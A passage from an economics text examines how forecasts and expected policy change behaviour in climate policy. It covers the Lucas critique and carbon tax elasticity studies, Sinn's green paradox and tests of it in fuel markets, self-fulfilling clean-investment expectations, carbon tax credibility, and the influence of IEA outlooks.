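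He also assumes that legislators will loosen a cap quickly when prices are unexpectedly high, because the firms that pay will complain, but will leave it alone when it is too loose. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, which limits CO2 from power stations in northeastern US states, is one exception. It began in 2009 with a cap far above actual emissions, and its members cut the cap by 45% in 2014. That correction took five years and a new agreement between the states, which is one reason some governments prefer caps and taxes that adjust under a preset rule.

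## The Lucas critique and estimates of what a carbon tax will do

To set a carbon tax that meets an emissions target, a government needs to know how much each dollar of tax reduces emissions. Modellers usually estimate this from the past, but because most of the past had no carbon tax, they rely on how people reacted to changes in the market price of fuel. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that such evidence can't show what a new policy will do, because people's behaviour depends on the policy they expect.

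### Lucas's argument

Lucas wrote the models that governments then relied on as a single equation:

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here y is the state of the economy, x is policy (such as a tax rate) and ε is random shocks. The fixed numbers θ describe behaviour, for example how much less fuel people buy when the price rises. Economists estimated θ from past data, put a different policy into x and calculated the result. This works only if θ stays the same when policy changes. Lucas thought it would not, because θ summarises decisions that people make in the light of what they expect. He replaced the single equation with two:

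xₜ = G(yₜ, λ, ηₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ(λ), εₜ)

G is the rule the government follows, λ is the rule's settings, and η is the government's unpredictable departures from the rule. Behaviour, θ(λ), now depends on those settings, so a government that changes its rule also changes how people respond. A model fitted under the old rule will give wrong predictions under the new one, however much data it uses.

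One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit that refunds part of the price of new machines. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by treating each one as a permanent price cut. Suppose a machine costs $100 and the credit is 10%. Lucas assumed that machines lose 15% of their value a year and that firms need a 14% return. Without a credit, owning the machine for a year costs $29, with $14 in forgone return and $15 in lost value. With a permanent credit, the firm pays $90, and because new machines still cost $90 a year later, the used one is then worth $76.50. Owning it for the year costs $26.10, which is $2.90 less than without the credit.

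Now suppose the credit lasts one year and returns, on average, after five years without it. A firm that buys in the credit year pays $90, and a year later its machine is worth $85, because its competitors have to pay full price again. The year's cost is only $17.60. In a year without the credit, the cost is $30.70, because the credit has a one-in-five chance of returning the next year and reducing the machine's value. The credit therefore lowers the year's cost by $13.10, 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit does. In Lucas's model, investment rises in proportion to this reduction, so Hall and Jorgenson's method would miss most of the effect. Lucas expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller if firms took time to adjust.

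Lucas mainly criticized the belief that governments could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In his model, firms produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected. Data from a period of steady inflation therefore show a trade-off between inflation and output, which disappears once the government raises inflation permanently and firms come to expect the higher rate. He agreed that the existing models made good short-term forecasts, but denied that this was evidence they could predict the effects of a new policy.

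Lucas credited much of the idea to earlier economists, including Frank Knight, Jan Tinbergen and Jacob Marschak. In 1938 Ragnar Frisch used the word "autonomous" for relations that would still hold if other parts of the economy changed. Trygve Haavelmo illustrated the idea in 1944 with a car. Tests on a flat, dry road can show exactly how fast the car goes at each throttle position, but that relation may no longer hold once something in the engine changes. In 1953 Marschak considered a firm whose product the government taxes. The firm can find its most profitable output from its own past results as long as the tax stays the same, but if the tax is about to change for the first time, it needs to know its customers' demand and its own costs.

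### A new rule and a published forecast

The Lucas critique and forecast feedback are easy to confuse, since in both a prediction can fail because people react. The Lucas critique is about reactions to a change in the policy rule, which would make the prediction fail even if the forecaster kept it secret. In forecast feedback, people react to the published forecast, and this can happen with no change in any rule, as when Merton's depositors ruined their bank although the banking laws had not changed.

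Even a forecast that allows for its own feedback is open to the Lucas critique if it leads governments to adopt a new rule. In the invented forecast for 2100, the strength of governments' reaction, k, depends on how large a tax they adopt and on how much each dollar of tax reduces emissions. Suppose a forecaster predicts the tax correctly but estimates its effect from past swings in fuel prices. If people respond more strongly to a lasting tax than to those swings, the forecaster's k will be too low and the published forecast too high.

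A government that reacts to forecasts can also pose a problem for Lucas's method. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman discusses an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that the method is open to its own critique. If a government might change its rule, sensible people will already have allowed for that, so their behaviour under the old rule partly reflects the chance of a new one. Grossman responds by modelling policy itself as a choice, which can improve forecasts. For CO2, this means modelling how governments decide on a tax, including how forecasts influence them, instead of treating the tax as set outside the model.

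### Fuel taxes in Sweden and British Columbia

A driver can cut fuel use at once by driving less, or over years by buying a different car. Suppose a more efficient car costs $1,500 extra and saves 150 litres a year for ten years. Ignoring interest, it saves $1,350 at 90 cents a litre, so the driver doesn't buy it. If a market shock raises the price by 20 cents for one year, the saving is $1,380, which is still too little. If a tax raises the price by 20 cents for all ten years, the saving is $1,650 and the car is worth buying. The price at the pump rises by the same amount in both cases, but a model fitted to short-lived price swings will miss the tax's effect on car purchases. In Lucas's investment credit example, the short-lived policy had the larger effect because firms can bring forward purchases to get the credit before it ends. His critique implies that the estimate will be wrong, but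 whether it is too high or too low depends on the decision involved.

Economists measure these reactions with an elasticity, the percentage change in demand for a 1% rise in price. *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions* (Andersson 2019) estimated separate elasticities for the Swedish carbon tax and for the rest of the gasoline price. Sweden extended its 25% value-added tax to transport fuel in 1990 and introduced a carbon tax in 1991. The carbon tax started at $30 a tonne of CO2 and had risen to $109 by 2004.

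To estimate what would have happened otherwise, Andersson built a "synthetic Sweden", a weighted mix of other rich countries whose transport emissions had closely followed Sweden's from 1960 to 1989. From 1990 to 2005, actual emissions were almost 11% lower than the synthetic ones in an average year. An earlier version of the study, *Cars, Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions* (Andersson, 2017), attributes 6.3% to the carbon tax alone and reports several checks:

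- **Luck.** Andersson pretended in turn that each of the 14 other countries had introduced the taxes. None diverged from its synthetic version as much as Sweden did, relative to how well the two had matched before. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 15.
- **Recession.** Sweden's economy shrank in the early 1990s, but by 1995 income per person was back in line with synthetic Sweden's, and emissions did not recover with it.
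- **The choice of countries.** Dropping one country at a time from the mix gave reductions between 8.8% and 13%.

Andersson then used gasoline consumption from 1970 to 2011 to estimate elasticities of −0.51 for the price without the carbon tax and −1.57 for the carbon tax. If these are right, a tax that raises the pump price by 10% cuts gasoline use by almost 16%, while a forecaster who relied on the price elasticity would have predicted 5%. The Swedish government made a smaller error of this kind when it simulated the tax with a price elasticity of −0.8. It estimated a cut of 1.7 million tonnes in 2005, while Andersson estimated 2.4 million.

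The threefold difference between the elasticities is less certain than the 11% cut. It is estimated from 42 annual observations, and the carbon tax was zero in half of them. The data also cover only gasoline, so a driver who switched to a diesel car counts as having cut consumption.

British Columbia introduced a carbon tax in July 2008 at 10 Canadian dollars a tonne and raised it in steps to $30 by 2012. Rivers and Schaufele (2015), in *Salience of carbon taxes in the gasoline market*, found that the tax reduced gasoline demand significantly more than an equal rise in the market price would have. They used monthly sales in Canada's provinces and controlled for permanent differences between provinces and for anything that affected all of them in the same month.

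*Refining the Evidence* (Lawley and Thivierge, 2018) reports that a carbon tax of five cents a litre cut gasoline use by 8.4%, four times the 2.1% cut from a five-cent rise in the market price. Rivers and Schaufele's 2013 draft had put the tax effect at 12.5%, seven times the price effect. It also found that the two effects could not be reliably distinguished using annual data.

Lawley and Thivierge pointed to another weakness. Vancouver's Canada Line rail service opened in 2009, soon after the tax began. When Rivers and Schaufele allowed for it, the effect of the tax was no longer statistically significant. Sales data also miss gasoline that residents bought in the United States, and cross-border shopping was growing at the time.

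Lawley and Thivierge avoided both problems by using a survey of household spending, with over 100,000 responses from 2001 to 2012. It records where people live and includes fuel they bought outside the province. They found that a five-cent tax reduced gasoline use by 8%, 2.9 times the effect of an equal rise in price. Their most cautious estimate was 5%, nearly twice their main estimate of the price effect. The reduction was 12% in Vancouver and 10% in smaller cities, but they found no evidence of a reduction in rural areas, where people have few alternatives to driving.

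### Why drivers might respond more to a tax

If the gap arises because drivers expect taxes to last, it fits Lucas's argument. Scott (2014) argues for this explanation in *Tax Salience vs. Price Uncertainty*. Forward-looking drivers should respond most to the parts of the price that best help them predict future prices, and taxes are more predictable than oil prices. Andersson said in an interview for the American Economic Association that taxes "often go up, but they rarely go down".

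*Consumer Valuation of Fuel Costs and the Effectiveness of Tax Policy* (Grigolon, Reynaert and Verboven) found that European car buyers undervalue future fuel costs only modestly, which is evidence that they look ahead. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute's *Carbon Taxes* estimates that about two-thirds of long-run fuel savings come from more efficient vehicles and a third from less driving, so expectations about future prices could matter a great deal.

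Several other explanations don't involve expected future prices. One is salience, where people notice a tax more because it is in the news. Another, suggested by Rivers and Schaufele, is that some drivers would like to cut their emissions but resent others who don't, and become more willing to do so once everyone has to pay.

Eßer (2026), in *Behavioral Effects of Carbon Pricing*, tested such effects in an experiment with about 2,600 people in Germany. Participants chose repeatedly between a train trip and a car trip as the price of fuel rose, and some saw how much of the fuel cost was a carbon price. On average, showing the carbon price reduced demand for fuel at the same total price, so expectations about future prices cannot be the whole explanation. In some groups, showing it tended to increase demand, apparently because people felt that paying the carbon price entitled them to drive.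 Information about how carbon pricing works reduced this effect.

Drivers may also react to the announcement of a tax, for example by filling up just before it starts, which would exaggerate the fall in sales afterwards. Rivers and Schaufele tested for this by leaving out the months around the start date, and their estimates barely changed. Few drivers can store more than a tank of fuel, which limits how much they can buy early.

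Refuelling across a border is a more serious problem, because it lowers fuel sales where the tax rises but doesn't lower emissions. Iraizoz and Labeaga (2025), in *How much do fuel taxes really cut fuel use?*, studied diesel in Spain, where regions could set their own fuel taxes between 2002 and 2019. A simple comparison of regional sales and prices gave an elasticity of −3.0. After they allowed for drivers who filled up in a neighbouring region, it was −0.7. They calculate that a 1% rise in diesel prices cuts Spanish emissions by 0.4 million tonnes a year, not the 1.6 million implied by the simple estimate. Earlier, Bajo-Buenestado (2015), in *Is a tax at the pump a good idea?*, used Spanish sales by province and found that taxes reduced demand more than equal price rises did. Cross-border refuelling may explain some of that difference.

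Two newer studies cast more general doubt on the gap:

- Bonnet, Fize and colleagues (2024), in *Is carbon tax truly more salient?*, used bank card data to study French drivers who buy fuel in Germany. These drivers reacted about as strongly to Germany's new carbon tax as to temporary cuts in ordinary fuel taxes. This counts against a special aversion to carbon taxes, but hardly against Scott's explanation. Choosing where to fill up is a decision for one day, so it shouldn't matter how long the tax will last.
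- Kilian and Zhou (2023), in *Heterogeneity in the Pass-Through from Oil to Gasoline Prices*, estimated the American price elasticity from differences in how strongly oil shocks affect gasoline prices in each state. This avoids a common bias. Strong demand pushes prices up, which can make drivers look less sensitive to price than they are. They put the elasticity near −0.3 until 2014 and about −0.2 since 2016. Bonnet and colleagues report that they also found drivers equally responsive to taxes and to the rest of the price.

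The Canadian household survey is the best evidence for a gap between how drivers respond to a carbon tax and how they respond to other price changes, because it accounts for cross-border refuelling and the new rail line. A forecaster could reasonably assume that drivers respond one to three times as strongly to a lasting tax. But nobody has shown that this range applies to power stations or steelworks, whose owners plan ahead far more carefully than most drivers.

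### Exposed numbers in long-run models

The Lucas critique applies to the numbers in a climate model that describe how people behave. Policy can't change some of the other numbers. For example, the share of CO2 that stays in the air is the same whether the CO2 comes from a taxed car or an untaxed one.

| Behavioural number | Usual evidence | What a lasting tax could change |
|---|---|---|
| Response of energy demand to price | Past swings in fuel prices | People replace cars and boilers as well as using them less |
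| Ease of replacing fossil fuels | Past fuel switching | Firms design new plants around other energy |
| Fall in CO2 emitted per dollar of output | Past trends | Engineers have more reason to find low-carbon methods |
| Fall in the cost of clean technology | Past cost trends | More installations bring costs down faster |
| Reaction of opinion to policy | Recent polls | Voters change their minds after paying the tax |

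Several of these numbers strongly influence the forecasts described earlier. Uncertainty about how easily fossil fuels can be replaced contributed most to the spread in Nordhaus and Yohe's 1983 forecast. Liu and Raftery's 5% chance of staying below 2°C depends on past trends in CO2 per dollar of output. The Lucas critique applies less to the response to price that Moore and colleagues used, because it was estimated from Sweden's actual carbon tax.

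More recent tax models also use widely varying estimates. *Do Distributional Concerns Justify Lower Environmental Taxes?* (2025) uses a main elasticity of 0.5 for carbon-intensive goods (omitting the minus sign) and also tests 0.25 and 0.75. It draws on changes in American gasoline taxes, which are better evidence for a carbon tax than changes in the oil price. *Modelling Distributional Impacts of Carbon Taxation* (2026), a review of such models, includes one set of short-run estimates that range from −0.004 to −2.01, with a median of −0.28.

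If these estimates are wrong, a tax based on them will miss its emissions target. In the previous section's example, a $150 tax was meant to cut emissions from 50 to 20 billion tonnes. Suppose the true response is 40% stronger than estimated, which is how much Andersson's estimate for 2005 exceeded the Swedish government's. The $150 tax would then cut emissions by 42 billion tonnes, to 8 billion. A tax of about $107 would have been enough to reach 20 billion.

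A government that thinks a $150 tax is politically impossible may give up on the target, although it could have met it with a $107 tax. There will then be no data on how people respond to a lasting tax, which is what it would take to correct the estimate.

### How much the critique matters in practice

In an influential 1982 reply, Christopher Sims argued that permanent changes of policy rule are rare. He held that people already regard most policy decisions as possible, so their reactions to similar decisions in the past remain a good guide to how they will react. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha developed the idea in *Modest Policy Interventions* (2003), where an intervention is modest if it doesn't lead people to revise their beliefs about the rule the government is following.

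By this standard, introducing even a small tax can be a big change. Gasoline prices in every Canadian province normally varied by well over five cents, yet drivers in British Columbia seem to have reacted to a five-cent carbon tax as something new. Once a tax exists, raising it from $30 to $35 a tonne is probably modest, and the response to earlier increases should be a fair guide to its effect. Introducing a worldwide tax of $150 a tonne, which would add about 35 cents to the price of a litre of gasoline, would not be modest.

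Economists who looked for the Lucas critique in data have often found little evidence of it. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the studies that cited Lucas and found almost no evidence that the critique mattered empirically. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer (2003) compared how stable different models of the American economy were across changes in monetary policy. Some models with forward-looking people, which were supposed to be immune to the critique, were less stable than models that extrapolated past behaviour.

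Jesper Lindé (2001) gave a reason not to conclude from such results that the Lucas critique is unimportant. He simulated an economy in which changes in policy altered behaviour, and applied a standard test to the data. In samples as short as those economists usually have, the test generally failed to detect this effect. Most of this research is also about monetary policy, where central banks had changed their rules several times. There are far fewer examples of a large, lasting carbon tax.

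A practical response is to keep the existing model and change how the people in it form expectations. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* did this with two models of the American economy, simulating different rates of money growth and assuming that people understood the policy. A climate modeller could similarly compare a tax that firms expect to last with one they expect the next government to repeal. Repeal is realistic, since British Columbia abolished its consumer carbon tax in April 2025.

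Lucas thought that economists could predict the effects of a rule only if people understood it, and concluded that policymakers who want to forecast citizens' response "must take the latter into their confidence". The effects of a carbon tax are easier to forecast if it rises on a published schedule than if each new government resets it, because the modeller and the owner of a power station can at least work from the same expected price.

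## How expectations of future policy and technology change behaviour today

If a government publishes a schedule of rising carbon taxes, some owners of oil fields and coal mines may sell more of their fuel before the tax begins. A forecast that policy will cut emissions could therefore raise them at first. But the same forecast may also lead a company to cancel a planned coal-fired power station, which lowers emissions before the tax begins. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how scarce the fuel is and how long the equipment lasts.

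### Selling before the tax arrives

In *Public policies against global warming* (2008), the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued that climate policy dealt with the demand for fossil fuels and ignored the people who own them. If those owners expect greener policies to lower the price they will get later, they extract their fuel faster. Sinn called this the "green paradox".

Suppose competing owners hold 100 barrels of oil that cost nothing to extract, and can sell them now or in 20 years. In each period, buyers want 150 barrels minus one for every dollar of the price. Money invested now grows by 50% over the 20 years, or about 2% a year. Owners divide their sales so that selling a barrel now and investing the money yields as much as selling it later. The later price must therefore be 1.5 times the present one. They sell 70 barrels now at $80 and 30 later at $120.

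Now suppose governments announce a $50 tax on each barrel sold in 20 years. If owners kept to their plan, a later barrel would bring them $70 after tax, which is worth only $47 today. So they sell more now, and the price drops, until a barrel again earns the same in both periods. If q is the number sold now and T is the expected tax, this happens when

1.5 × (150 − q) = 50 + q − T,

which gives q = 70 + 0.4T. With a $50 tax, owners sell 90 barrels now at $60 and 10 later at $140, of which they keep $90. The world still burns 100 barrels, but 20 of them 20 years earlier.

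The rush depends on how fast the tax rises. If the government charges $50 in both periods, owners sell only 60 barrels now, because waiting postpones the tax bill. If it charges $50 now and $75 later, so that the tax grows at the rate of interest, they sell 70, as they would with no tax. Only a tax that grows faster than the rate of interest brings sales forward. In an earlier version of his article, Sinn (2007) therefore favoured a constant tax per unit of carbon and warned against percentage taxes that rise over time.

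This applies to the carbon prices that Hänsel and colleagues calculated for the 2°C target. An oil company that can earn 5% a year elsewhere would have a reason to sell sooner if the carbon price started at $25 and rose by 8% a year, and a reason to sell later if it started at $100 and rose by 2% a year. The path with the lowest starting price is therefore the most likely to raise emissions at first.

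### Where the argument fails

Sinn's argument is strongest when the fuel is scarce and cheap to extract. The table shows the effect of a $50 tax on later sales in the example under two other assumptions. In the second row, each barrel costs a dollar more to extract than the one before, because owners use the easiest deposits first. In the third row, there is more fuel than anyone will buy, and every barrel costs $80 to extract.

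| Fuel | Sold now + later, no tax | Sold now + later, $50 tax expected later |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units, free to extract | 70 + 30 = 100 | 90 + 10 = 100 |
| Costs rise with each unit | 60 + 45 = 105 | 70 + 15 = 85 |
| Unlimited at $80 a unit | 70 + 70 = 140 | 70 + 20 = 90 |

With rising costs, owners still sell 10 more units now, but the tax leaves 20 in the ground for good. Economists would call this a weak green paradox, in which emissions rise for a while. In a strong one, total climate damage rises too. With unlimited fuel, owners have no reason to sell sooner. Competition has already pushed the price down to $80, so they make no profit on any unit and lose nothing by selling fewer later.

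Coal is closer to the last row than oil is. In 2012, proven reserves were enough for 112 years of coal production and 54 years of oil production at that year's rates. Coal also emits the most CO2 per unit of energy, so the argument is weakest for the fuel that matters most to the climate.

Long-lived equipment can reverse the effect. Suppose a well costs $125 to drill and produces one barrel now and one in 20 years. At a price of $80 in both periods it is worth drilling, because the later barrel is worth $53 today and the two together $133. If the owner expects to pay a $50 tax on the later barrel, that barrel is worth only $20 today and the two together $100. The owner doesn't drill the well, so the untaxed first barrel stays in the ground too. The same reasoning applies to a coal-fired power station, which takes decades to repay its cost.

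### Tests in American fuel markets

The acid rain law that the United States passed in 1990 gave economists an early test of how people respond to a policy before it takes effect. Its limits on sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations began in 1995, so mine owners had four years to sell coal before it became harder to sell. *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) compared the older plants that the law covered first with plants that already faced strict federal rules.

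Coal for immediate delivery (on the "spot" market) was about 9% cheaper in 1990–92 than in 1987–89, after adjusting for coal quality, transport costs and the price of natural gas. Yet the older plants as a group did not burn more coal than the comparison plants. Most of the older plants had bought their coal years ahead under long contracts. Those that bought more than 40% of their coal on the spot market increased their use by roughly 14–17% relative to the other older plants. The older plants also switched to coal with less sulphur.

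Comparing plants gives good evidence about how much coal they burned. The price fall is weaker evidence because every mine sold in the same market, so there were no unaffected prices to compare. Prices had also changed by more than 9% from one year to the next before the law, so something else could explain the drop.

*Green Expectations* (Lemoine, 2017) uses the collapse of a US Senate climate bill to test whether the prospect of a limit on emissions had been holding coal prices down. The bill was similar to the Waxman-Markey bill, which the House of Representatives passed in 2009, and would have limited emissions from 2013. Senator Lindsey Graham abandoned it over a weekend in April 2010, just before its sponsors were due to present it. If the prospect of a limit had been lowering prices, they should have risen when the bill failed. Coal futures, which are contracts for later delivery,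 did rise, by $1.30 a short ton according to a 2013 draft.

The published article attributes the rise mainly to storage. While the bill seemed likely to pass, people expected coal to be worth less later, so there was less reason to stockpile it. When the bill failed, stockpiling became more worthwhile again. Lemoine estimates that the Senate's work on the bill may have added more than 12 million tons of CO2 up to April 2010, about 0.2% of annual US emissions. Because the bill failed, no later cuts offset these emissions.

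A test that depends on one weekend can be distorted by other events around that time. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig had exploded a few days earlier, and Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, point out that it is hard to separate the explosion's effect from that of the news. They also found that betting market odds did little to establish when the news came out. The odds of a climate law fell by five points on the Saturday and five on the Sunday, then rose by almost five on the Monday.

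Norman and Schlenker therefore used daily data from May 2009 to December 2010. The betting market Intrade sold a contract that paid a dollar if the United States set up emissions trading by the end of 2010, so its price in cents approximated the percentage probability of that happening. The price peaked at 57 cents when the House passed the bill. They compared daily changes in that price with daily changes in the prices of oil futures for delivery one to 24 months ahead, controlling for movements in the stock market.

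Moving from no chance of a law to certainty lowered oil futures by 3.4%. On the 26 days when the odds moved by at least five points, the estimate was 7.1%. Several checks support the idea that the odds moved oil and not the reverse:

- Tomorrow's change in the odds did not predict today's oil price.
- Copper and aluminium prices did not respond, although they also fall when traders expect a weaker economy.
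- Contracts for more distant delivery fell slightly more than near ones, whereas ordinary oil shocks fade with distance.
- Oil stocks fell along with prices. When prices drop because people want less oil today, stocks normally build up.

Oil futures also fell, by 0.5–0.9%, on two days when court news pointed towards tighter emissions limits: reports in 2006 that a key US Supreme Court justice might let states sue over CO2, and a Dutch ruling in 2015 that the government must cut emissions faster. Coal futures did not respond significantly, which is consistent with oil being scarce and coal abundant.

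Norman and Schlenker conclude that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption by about 2% before its limits took effect. Their earlier estimate was 2–4%. This result is less certain than their price result because they did not observe any extra consumption. They calculated it from the fall in price, using an estimate that a 1% price fall eventually raises consumption by 0.6%. Drivers take years to respond that fully. With the short-run figure of 0.26%, which they use elsewhere in the paper, the increase would be only about 0.9%. The oil price could also fall because consumption is falling, if people who expect climate laws buy fewer cars and boilers that burn oil.

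### Oil wells that nobody drills

Kellogg (2024), in *The End of Oil*, weighed the rush to sell against the reluctance to drill using a model of world oil supply in which producers pay for wells up front and output then declines. Demand in the model falls to zero over 75 years. Kellogg ran it once with producers who foresee the whole decline and once with producers who always expect demand to stay at its current level. The difference between the two runs is the effect of expectations alone.

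Oil producers who anticipated the decline in demand extracted 4.8% less in total than those who didn't, and 27% less than they would have if demand had never fallen. They also invested 2% less at the start, before demand had changed, according to a University of Chicago summary, *Anticipating the end of oil leads most producers to make cuts*.

The result is an average over producers who behave differently. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can extract cheaply and, in the model, accept a 3% return, so their oil in the ground is valuable and they sell it sooner. Most others need a 9% return and make little profit beyond it, so compared with the Gulf producers they lose less by waiting and more if a well proves unprofitable. Shale producers hardly react, because their wells lose 30% of their output each year and pay back quickly.

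Kellogg then looked for assumptions under which the green paradox would return. If wells paid off immediately, expectations of falling demand raised total extraction by 2.3%. If every producer also accepted a 3% return, the increase was 11%. The model can also produce lower oil prices before demand starts to fall even when total extraction drops, so Norman and Schlenker's price result doesn't contradict the model.

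The amount of oil demand that remains also matters. Norman and Schlenker note that if 15% of demand survives, for uses such as aviation and plastics, producers in Kellogg's model extract almost all their reserves. A forecast of a slow, partial decline would discourage drilling much less than a forecast of a complete one.

Kellogg cites two studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether the December 2015 Paris Agreement raised or lowered oil investment. Albuquerque, Kruttli and colleagues (2025), in *Financing and the Green Paradox*, found that firms exposed to climate rules invested more before Paris and the Waxman-Markey bill, apparently because they expected borrowing to become more expensive, and that they emitted more after Paris. But the oil price crash of 2014 to 2016 complicates any comparison of energy firms before and after the agreement. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond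 Brown*, found that the crash, rather than fear of climate policy, explains most of the apparent rise after Paris in what investors charge carbon-intensive firms.

In *The Green Paradox*, Sinn (2015) still maintained that early selling explains why green policies had failed to slow carbon extraction. The evidence supports a much smaller effect. Expected policy does move fuel prices within a day, but it raises fuel burning by a percent or two at most, and for oil as a whole, the drop in output from wells that are never drilled probably outweighs that increase.

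### Investment that makes its own forecast true

When a forecast of falling oil use discourages companies from drilling new wells, the forecast becomes more likely to come true. This effect can be much stronger where each investment makes the next one more profitable.

Suppose 100 firms must each choose between a fossil-fuel factory, which earns $10 million a year, and a clean one. A clean factory earns $5 million plus $0.1 million for every firm that builds clean, because more buyers mean cheaper parts and more trained workers. The two earn the same if 50 firms build clean, so a firm will choose clean if it expects more than 50 to do so and fossil fuel if it expects fewer. If every firm believes a forecast of 30 clean factories, none will build one, and if every firm believes a forecast of 70, all 100 will, so only forecasts of 0 and 100 reliably come true.

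*Carbon Lock-In* (2017), by Gerard van der Meijden and Sjak Smulders, presents a model of economic growth in which investors' expectations about energy can be self-fulfilling. When investors expect fossil fuels to last, they invest in technology that uses those fuels more efficiently, which keeps the fuels competitive. If they instead expect a switch to renewables, they have little reason to make that investment, and the switch happens. Smulders and Sophie Zhou later found a similar effect in research, where inventing clean technology is more profitable if others are expected to use clean technology too.

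Paul Krugman's *History versus Expectations* (1991) showed that beliefs can decide the outcome if investors can switch quickly, value distant profits highly and gain a lot from one another's choices. Otherwise the starting point decides it. Lucas Bretschger and Andreas Schaefer applied the same reasoning to energy in 2017. Steelworks and power stations last for decades, so forecasts probably have less power over those industries than over the markets for cars or heat pumps.

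The size of the mutual benefit also matters. If each clean factory added only $0.03 million to the others' earnings, a hundred of them would earn $8 million each, and fossil fuel would be the better investment whatever people believed. Such benefits can be large, as with solar panels, whose price has fallen by roughly a fifth each time total production has doubled. But falling prices alone do not prove that beliefs could have kept the world on fossil fuels. Researchers would also have to show that the gains were too small to attract the first investors but large enough to reward everyone if they all invested together. In the models, researchers assume this rather than measure it.

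A carbon price can remove the bad outcome. If a fossil factory in the example has to pay $5 million a year for its emissions, it is left with $5 million, and even a lone clean factory earns slightly more than that. All the firms then build clean factories, and none of them has to pay. This works only if firms believe the government would collect the money.

### A tax that investors expect to end

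Suppose a company can build a low-carbon plant that avoids a million tonnes of CO2 a year for 20 years. With a carbon tax of $50 a tonne, it saves $50 million a year, which is worth about $530 million today at an interest rate of 7%. If the company thinks there is a one-in-ten chance each year that the government will repeal the tax for good, the expected saving is worth about $256 million. A certain tax of about $24 a tonne would give the company the same incentive to build. To match the incentive of a certain $50 tax, the government would have to charge about $103 a tonne.

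Doubt about whether a carbon tax will last mainly weakens its effect on long-lived equipment, where the largest emissions cuts have to come from. A forecaster who estimates the response from a period when people trusted the tax would therefore overestimate the cuts from a tax that people doubt. This is an example of the Lucas critique.

Companies have reason to doubt that climate policies will last. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and abolished it in 2014. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (Gavriilidis, Kanzig and colleagues, 2026) describes ever larger swings in US policy. Under President Obama, an attempt at carbon pricing failed and regulation followed. President Trump then deregulated, President Biden introduced subsidies, and Trump supported fossil fuels when he returned to office.

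Firms also have reason to doubt even a government that means well. The government gains by promising a high future carbon tax, because the promise persuades firms to build clean plants. Firms can foresee that once they have built the plants, which won't disappear, the government will gain by cutting the tax to please voters. *Credible Carbon Policy* (Dieter Helm, Cameron Hepburn and Richard Mash, 2003) made this point and suggested handing the decision to an independent body, as many countries do with interest rates.

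The expectation that a carbon tax will be repealed can be self-fulfilling. If firms think the tax will not last, they don't build low-carbon plants, so they pay the full tax every year and lobby against it. If they think it will last, they build the plants, pay little tax, and want the government to keep it because it protects them from dirtier competitors. A published prediction that the next government will abolish the tax could therefore make it easier to abolish.

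In a model of the American economy, Stephie Fried, Kevin Novan and William Peterman (2022) found that the mere risk of a carbon tax lowers emissions because firms invest less in total and choose cleaner equipment. In the model, an actual carbon tax would achieve the same cut at less than half the cost.

### The International Energy Agency's outlooks

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the best-known energy predictions, though it says its *World Energy Outlook* contains "multiple scenarios, none of which is a forecast". Campaigners on both sides of the debate accuse it of influencing the outcomes it describes.

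For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency's main scenario projected that yearly installations of solar panels would level off, while actual installations grew from about 8 gigawatts in 2009 to more than 400 in 2023. Supporters of renewables complain that these low projections persuaded governments and banks to invest less.

The IEA's scenario underestimated solar growth year after year, but this doesn't show that it influenced that growth. A strongly self-fulfilling forecast would have come true. Solar power might still have grown even faster without the scenario, but there is a simpler explanation for the error. The scenario mostly kept policy close to what governments had already announced, while Germany, China and others kept adding support, which then made panels cheaper. To show influence, a researcher would need something like bank records showing loans refused because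 of the IEA's numbers.

The opposite complaint helped change the IEA's outlook in 2025. The agency brought back its current-policies scenario, in which oil and gas demand keeps rising through 2050, as Axios reported in *Influential study sees momentum ebbing on cutting global CO2 emissions* (2025). In the stated-policies scenario, which also includes measures governments have said they intend to take, fossil-fuel use peaks before 2030 and warming reaches 2.5°C this century.

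The IEA brought back the scenario after pressure from the Trump administration, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030*. The Institute for Energy Research, which campaigns for fossil fuels, says the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, forced the change. It also says the IEA had last published the scenario in 2019 and that oil use in the new version reaches 113 million barrels a day by 2050.

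This is good evidence that politics influenced the outlook, but not that the outlook influences energy use. It does show that people in power believe the outlook has that effect. The National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank, similarly complained in *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts* that unrealistic scenarios could lead to "misallocations of both political and financial capital". Axios wrote only that the outlook "could influence" policymakers and investors.

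Investors can also compare the IEA's projections with others. Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) includes them alongside projections from oil companies and other forecasters. Coal power falls by 21% by 2050 in the IEA's current-policies scenario, the smallest fall in any of the scenarios, and by 48% in the median scenario. A company that reads several outlooks is less likely to follow an unusual one.

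A better test would use Norman and Schlenker's method. The IEA released the 2025 edition on a known morning, so if traders learned anything from it, prices of oil futures and solar company shares should have moved more than usual that day. A price change would only show that traders took notice. It would take years of investment data to show that the edition changed how much anyone built.

### CO2 removal that scenarios count on

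Of the 116 scenarios in the IPCC's 2014 report that were likely to keep warming below 2°C, 101 removed CO2 from the air on a large scale later in the century, mostly by burning plants for energy and burying the resulting CO2. Hardly anyone had done this. Silke Beck and Martin Mahony argued in *The IPCC and the politics of anticipation* (2017) that such scenarios do more than explore the future. By making an untested technology look like a normal part of climate policy, the scenarios may make a target seem reachable with fewer emissions cuts now.

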